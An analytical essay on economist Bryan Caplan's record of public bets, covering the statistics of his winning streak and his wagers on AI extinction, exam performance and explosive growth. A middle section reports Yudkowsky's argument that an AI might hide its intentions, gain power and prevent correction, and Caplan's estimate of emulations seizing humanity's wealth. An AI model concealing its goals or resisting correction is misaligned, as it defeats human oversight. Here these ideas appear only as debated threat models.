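In April 2016 Caplan published a list of 22 bets. He had won nine and lost none, and thirteen were still pending. He had 14 wins by June 2017, 19 by November 2019 and 20 in January 2020, after the EU bet. That month he put the full list in a public spreadsheet. He reported a 21st win in August 2020 and gave his record as 23 out of 23 when he launched Bet On It in March 2022. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) put the total at more than 20 with no losses.

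Caplan took the EU bet with at least two people, Steyn and the economist David Henderson, but counted it only once, so multiple opponents do not inflate his record. But the record gives equal weight to very different bets. In 2007 he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president, and in 2013 he staked $100 against $3 that inflation would not pass 5 percent before the end of 2015. To expect a profit, he had to be more than 99 percent sure of the first outcome and 97 percent sure of the second. The two wins earned him $4 in total, and each counts as much in his record as his win over Quiggin.

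### What 23 straight wins can show

In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan accepts that a single bet shows little about anyone's judgment. He compares one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a long record to a tennis ranking. He writes that someone who wins 14 out of 14 bets, as he had at the time, "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

The chance of winning all 23 bets depends on how safe they were. If each bet has the same chance *p* of winning and the results are independent, that chance is *p*²³.

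| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 97% | 50% |

Luck can't plausibly explain Caplan's record if his bets were coin tosses. But if he had a 95 percent chance of winning each one, nearly a third of people who took the same bets would have won them all.

Sumner wrote on Econlib in January 2020 that he would have taken Caplan's side of most of the first 20 bets, and would have expected to win about 16. With an 80 percent chance of winning each bet, the chance of winning all 20 is about 1 in 87. That is much higher than the roughly one in a million chance of calling 20 coin tosses correctly, but it still suggests that Caplan either did better than a sensible economist would have or was quite lucky.

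Some of the bets were close. Besides the EU bet, Sumner mentioned one on the 2016 presidential election, which a few votes in the Rust Belt could have reversed. He also mentioned Caplan's January 2008 bet that gasoline would cost no more than $3 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, ten years later. Sumner thought Caplan might have lost that one without the fracking boom. If Caplan had a 50 percent chance of winning each of these three bets and a 95 percent chance of winning each of the other twenty, his chance of winning all 23 falls from 31 percent to about 4.5 percent.

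Some of the results were correlated, however. Between 2009 and 2013 Caplan bet the Austrian economist Bob Murphy that inflation would stay below 10 percent, another opponent that it would stay below 5 percent, the blogger Mish that unemployment would fall below 8 percent, and Cowen that it would fall below 5 percent. He won all four because the economy recovered in the ordinary way and inflation stayed low. Sumner credits such wins to a correct theory of recessions, in which wages adjust slowly and unemployment then returns to normal. If each bet had a 90 percent chance of success, counting these four as one would raise the chance of winning every bet from 9 to 12 percent.

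A larger difficulty is that Caplan bets only with people who accept his terms. In a 2013 tweet quoted by Econlib (2013), he complained that getting people who were wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth". Those who accept may be unusually overconfident or may not mind losing $50. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, called the record amazing and credited Caplan's skill in choosing "what pitches to swing at". People bring him strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. One of Gelman's readers objected that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down.

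Caplan decides which public statements to make, so he still has some choice over his bets even though the Bettor's Oath commits him to bet on those statements or retract them. The oath also lets him refine a claim until he is comfortable with it. His tennis comparison fails here because a ranked player has to face other ranked players, while Caplan can build a perfect record without betting against anyone who forecasts well. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, made a similar objection under Sumner's post, saying that even-odds wins against a market or an expert consensus would be more impressive.

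Sumner (2016), in *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets*, proposed that Caplan takes the consensus view, meaning the view a betting market would take if one existed. Caplan, in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, called this circular because it does not explain how he guesses the market view when there is no market. He credited his record to two habits. He starts from long-run averages and presumes that the latest news is a distraction, as he did with Cowen when he went through the unemployment figures back to 1948. He also looks for people who exaggerate. When the columnist John Podhoretz wrote that the Iran nuclear deal effectively ensured an Iranian bomb within ten years, Caplan tried unsuccessfully to get him to bet.

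This account largely agrees with Gelman's. Choosing good bets is a skill that many commentators plainly lack, but it differs from forecasting questions that divide well-informed people, and Caplan's record contains few such questions. Starting from averages also leaves a forecaster unprepared for rare events. In August 2020, while celebrating his 21st win, Caplan admitted that he had not foreseen the pandemic, the global shutdown or the stock market's full recovery.

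The wording of a bet matters too, because an opponent who has predicted a collapse usually agrees to a much milder claim once he has to name a date and a measure. Caplan has noticed the other side doing this. The biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a famous bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon in 1990, and he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed 15 new bets. In *Truth Serum*, Caplan relayed the verdict that the two had chosen a mixture of bets they could win and bets that are hard to measure.

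A fairer test would use odds that other people set in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus began collecting such odds for nine of Caplan's wagers in March 2024. If forecasters give him an 80 percent chance on each of ten bets, he should win about eight, and only a better result would count in his favor.

One of the nine questions concerns a bet he made in 2014 with Yoram Bauman, an economist who also performs as a comedian. Caplan wins if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. His readers regard this as a certain loss, and one noted in January 2020 that Caplan himself expected to lose. A bet on AI may end his streak sooner. One loss would barely change the comparison with coin tosses, since the chance of winning at least 23 of 24 tosses is about 1 in 670,000. The climate bet does show that his reliance on long-run averages,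 which works well for unemployment because it rises and falls around a fairly stable level, works poorly for a temperature that keeps rising.

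## How he came to bet on AI

Caplan wrote about catastrophe for years before he bet on it. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković asked him for a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they were editing about possible worldwide disasters. Caplan explained in *What the Future Holds* that most of the other contributors were natural scientists writing about threats such as asteroids and nuclear war. His chapter was about the possibility of a lasting totalitarian world government.

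Totalitarian rule did not last long in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany survived less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both relaxed after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought such governments were weakest when power passed to new leaders, who could lose faith in the system if they saw how people lived elsewhere. But a country that shut its future leaders off from the outside world would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan thought any move toward one was the great political danger. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more.

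Caplan (2008) wrote on EconLog that August that only nuclear war gave him pause in the rest of the book, and that he doubted AI or any other danger on the list threatened him more than flying did. He still thought the dangers were worth studying. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of seven billion people costs $70 billion, so a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. One reader objected that the $70 billion leaves out the future that extinction would prevent, which might last billions of years. Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade countries to unite under one government, and so lead to the tyranny he had described.

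### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In March 2016 Caplan (2016) challenged people he called "selectively morbid", who worry about one possible disaster and ignore others. He argued that industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration had each done great good so far, and that anyone could imagine each of them ending in ruin. To estimate the danger, he would start from the base rate, meaning how often such disasters have happened before. He thought this rate must be very low, or humanity would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age. He would worry even less if a trend had gone well for centuries, or if people had been predicting its terrible end for just as long.

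This base rate is weaker evidence than it looks. As one reader pointed out, nobody had the means to destroy humanity until a few generations ago, so most of history can't show how safely people handle such means. Anyone looking back would also find that humanity had survived, even if survival had been unlikely. Computers had existed for only about seventy years, so the length of the record was less reassuring about AI than about industrialization.

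Yudkowsky replied with a list of premises and asked which of them Caplan denied:

- *Orthogonality.* An intelligent system can pursue any goal, so an AI will not be kind just because it is clever.
- *Instrumental convergence.* Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no hatred of people, but it could use their atoms.
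- *Rapid capability gain.* AI could become much more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.

Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem and gave reasons to think it was hard. Engineers have to get a space probe right before launch because they can't retrieve it afterward, and a flawed superhuman AI might likewise prevent anyone from correcting it. He also rejected past progress as grounds for reassurance. If astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no reason to expect it to miss. Yudkowsky thought he had a comparable causal account of how AI could destroy the world, but not of how immigration would.

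In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted instrumental convergence, but he denied that rapid capability gain was plausible. He thought Hanson had won an earlier debate with Yudkowsky over whether a single AI could suddenly race ahead of everyone else, and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Companies were running driverless taxis in several American cities before the ten years were up. He also rejected the conclusion, writing that humans are not automatically nice either and that he expected dangerous AIs mainly because governments would build them on purpose. That worried him no more than the existence of dangerous governments already did. In a comment for Vox, which Econlib quoted, he called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid".

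One reader objected that if a paperclip maximizer is dangerous without hating anyone, somebody could build one by accident, without a malicious government. Caplan can answer that an AI of roughly human ability could not do much harm, but his case then depends almost entirely on AI not becoming vastly more capable than people.

Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had given no probability and no date. In a comment under Caplan's 2016 post, Yudkowsky said that nobody could forecast the year, but that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as before two years after an AI could match people at everything a one-hour conversation can test.

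### The dispute over *The Age of Em*

Three months after siding with Hanson against Yudkowsky, Caplan attacked the forecast in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. The book describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems think so fast that they experience thousands of years in one human year. They earn barely enough to live on, while ordinary humans retire on their investments. Hanson expected the economy to double about once a month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

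He had two arguments for this speed. First, some 3D printers could make about half of their own parts in three days, which suggested that a factory could copy itself in weeks or months. Second, growth had sped up enormously when people turned from foraging to farming, and again when they turned to industry, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

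In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan answered that hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning, would get in the way. He thought monthly doubling had almost no chance to begin with, and that two thin arguments could not make it probable. He went further in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, writing that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry, which obstacles delayed but did not prevent. He suspected that Caplan would have given manned flight a very low chance in 1850. Hanson's examples show that a general appeal to bottlenecks would also rule out changes that did happen, but they don't establish that the next jump will be as large as the earlier ones.

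They also disagreed about whether humans would survive. Hanson hoped that ems would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and markets. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, and about 100 generations passed in a human year, the yearly chance would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or roughly 40 percent. In a rejoinder on *The Age of Em*, he said this meant humans would probably be wiped out within a year. A 40 percent chance is too low to support that, although it rises to 64 percent over two years.

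Caplan did not believe in this danger, because he expected people to copy the most docile and hardworking brains available, which would make ems safe. In an exchange that Hanson reported in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan said that if so, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. By the summer of 2016, he had two reasons not to worry. He thought that AI would be obedient and that the economy could not change very fast, and he later bet on both conclusions.

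### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before January 1, 2030. Because no one could collect winnings after human extinction, Caplan paid first. Under the terms in his *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

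Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. He said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view that the world would end by 2030.

For Caplan, the bet is a loan that doubles in thirteen years, a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If he could safely earn 2 percent elsewhere, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. The bet has a higher expected value than that if his chance of receiving $200 is above about 65 percent (129/200). He receives it only if humanity survives and Yudkowsky is willing and able to pay.

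The 65 percent figure assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $100 before the world ended. If he would have saved it, the end of the world would have made those savings worthless too. Lending to Yudkowsky would then be the better choice however small the chance of survival, as long as Yudkowsky repaid him. This is why Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

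The April 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn (whom Caplan calls "Colburn") works the same way. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to the same date. That is a return of about 21 percent a year over about 3.7 years. If safe savings still earn 2 percent, the chance of survival at which Caplan breaks even falls to about 54 percent. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he had a much better deal than in 2017, but that pessimists should think the reverse because AI had developed much faster than most people expected.

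Sumner objected under Caplan's 2017 announcement that the bet is "really just a loan", because a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, however likely he thinks doom is. The bet also gains him nothing if he has to set aside enough money to repay it.

Colbourn had already heard these arguments. In 2024 he took €10,000 from Vasco Grilo and promised to repay €20,000, plus inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The money went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In the comments on Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one critic told Colbourn to borrow the money and repay perhaps €15,000. Colbourn answered that he could not get a bank loan, that he mainly wanted to show he was serious, and that money for PauseAI was worth far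 more then than it would be in 2028.

Caplan replies that pessimists who meant what they said would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom within a few years. It has less force against someone who puts the chance at 30 percent, since he would have a 70 percent chance of having to repay everything. A pessimist may also have reason to invest instead of spending. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered a similar challenge from Cowen by noting that the people he knew who feared AI had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful whether or not it then kills everyone.

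### The exam bet

In January 2023, Caplan tested his doubts about AI by giving ChatGPT his latest midterm in labor economics. Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan called it only a little amazing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this reaction to dismissing a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten.

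Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, offered Caplan a bet, and Caplan set out the terms in *AI Bet!*. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Each man bet $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance. Caplan grades the exams, and Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair.

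Caplan said that at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. A reader replied that someone who reasons this way will be right about most technologies but miss every important one until it is too obvious to ignore.

OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months. Barnett gave it the same labor exam and scored its answers at 66, as he reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan graded a separate attempt and gave it 73, the fourth-highest score in the class. The answers still contained elementary mistakes, such as missing that licensing mechanics raises their wages by reducing their number. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly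 failed me," he admitted. He did not concede, and gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

Friends assured Caplan that GPT-4 had not seen the old exam or his post about it during training, but to remove the doubt he tried an exam from a brand-new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed once he had touched Jesus's wounds. Some readers complained that the exam rewarded agreement with Caplan's politics. GPT-4 lost points, for instance, for not saying that the purpose of an experiment with a universal basic income is to show believers their mistake. Such grading makes an A harder to get for a model that does not share his opinions, so it does not explain GPT-4's high score.

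In July 2023 Caplan wrote that Barnett seemed likely to win, but he does not appear to have conceded since. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by late 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Aaronson as saying he no longer expects anyone ever to need him to prove a theorem.

### The growth bets

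Caplan lost confidence in his view of AI's abilities but kept his view of the economy. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a second bet he made with Barnett that July. Barnett wins if, in any single year before January 1, 2043, real gross world product (the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year) exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a crash does not count. If Barnett wins, Caplan pays him the current value of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought on July 27, 2023. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of those shares. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would matter little after such a boom. Caplan can expect to profit on average if he puts the chance of explosive growth below 500/2,500, or 20 percent.

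Barnett argues that the supply of workers has always limited growth, because people take decades to raise and train. He says companies can copy an AI worker as cheaply as any other software, and the copies can also work on improving AI. Caplan answers with the bottlenecks he raised against Hanson, above all political ones. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when builders have to wait a decade for permits. That is a good argument against doubling, but Caplan loses the bet if output grows by 30 percent in a year.

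A later bet is with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy drastically but is unsure whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts rise with inflation. Karnofsky should take the bet if he thinks the chance that one or the other extreme happens is above 1 in 6.

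Output must grow about 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3 percent, roughly the normal pace, it would rise by only about 80 percent. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every past twenty-year period. Steady growth of 10 percent would win Karnofsky the bet within fifteen years, but Barnett would collect nothing. Caplan is the judge, but he has to pay if it is plausible that output crossed either threshold. He has also promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AIs run in space.

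Other people have since bet far more on a similar question. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds are the same as in Caplan's bet with Barnett, but the deadline is nine years earlier and the required growth rate is half as high.

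### Past technologies or AI's own trend

Caplan still expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. His opponents think AI's own rate of improvement is better evidence than the history of other inventions. Strong evidence can quickly outweigh a base rate. Suppose AI starts with a 5 percent chance of being the rare technology that lives up to its promise. If it is, a jump from a D to an A within three months has a 50 percent chance of happening, and if it isn't, a 2 percent chance. After the jump, the chance that AI is that rare technology is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.019), or about 57 percent.

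Caplan made this kind of adjustment about exams, calling GPT-4 the exception to the rule, but he has not made one about extinction. In April 2026 he scoffed at the idea with a "Bah!" in a post that also acknowledged how fast AI had developed. Yet in 2016 he had denied the premise that AI's capabilities could grow very rapidly, and base rates had misled him on that point. GPT-4's grades weakened his main reason for thinking that the question of AI escaping human control would not arise, although they did not show that an AI could escape or would want to.

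The exam results are weaker evidence against his view of growth, because an economy can have brilliant AI and still be held back by slower steps in production. If a house takes ten months of permits and two months of building, robots that build it instantly cut the total from twelve months to ten, and a builder finishes only 20 percent more houses. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to such "weak links" and cites a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040. The argument fails if AI also removes the slow steps, or if a country that drops its permit rules pulls far ahead of the rest, as Hanson suggested in 2016.

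Most experts are closer to Caplan than to Barnett on this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Asked to assume that AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the median economist forecast 3.5 percent growth by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because none ever has, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its own *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Caplan makes the same kind of appeal to precedent. The survey supports his central forecast for growth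 more than his odds, since an economist whose best guess is 3.5 percent could still see a 1 in 5 chance of explosive growth.
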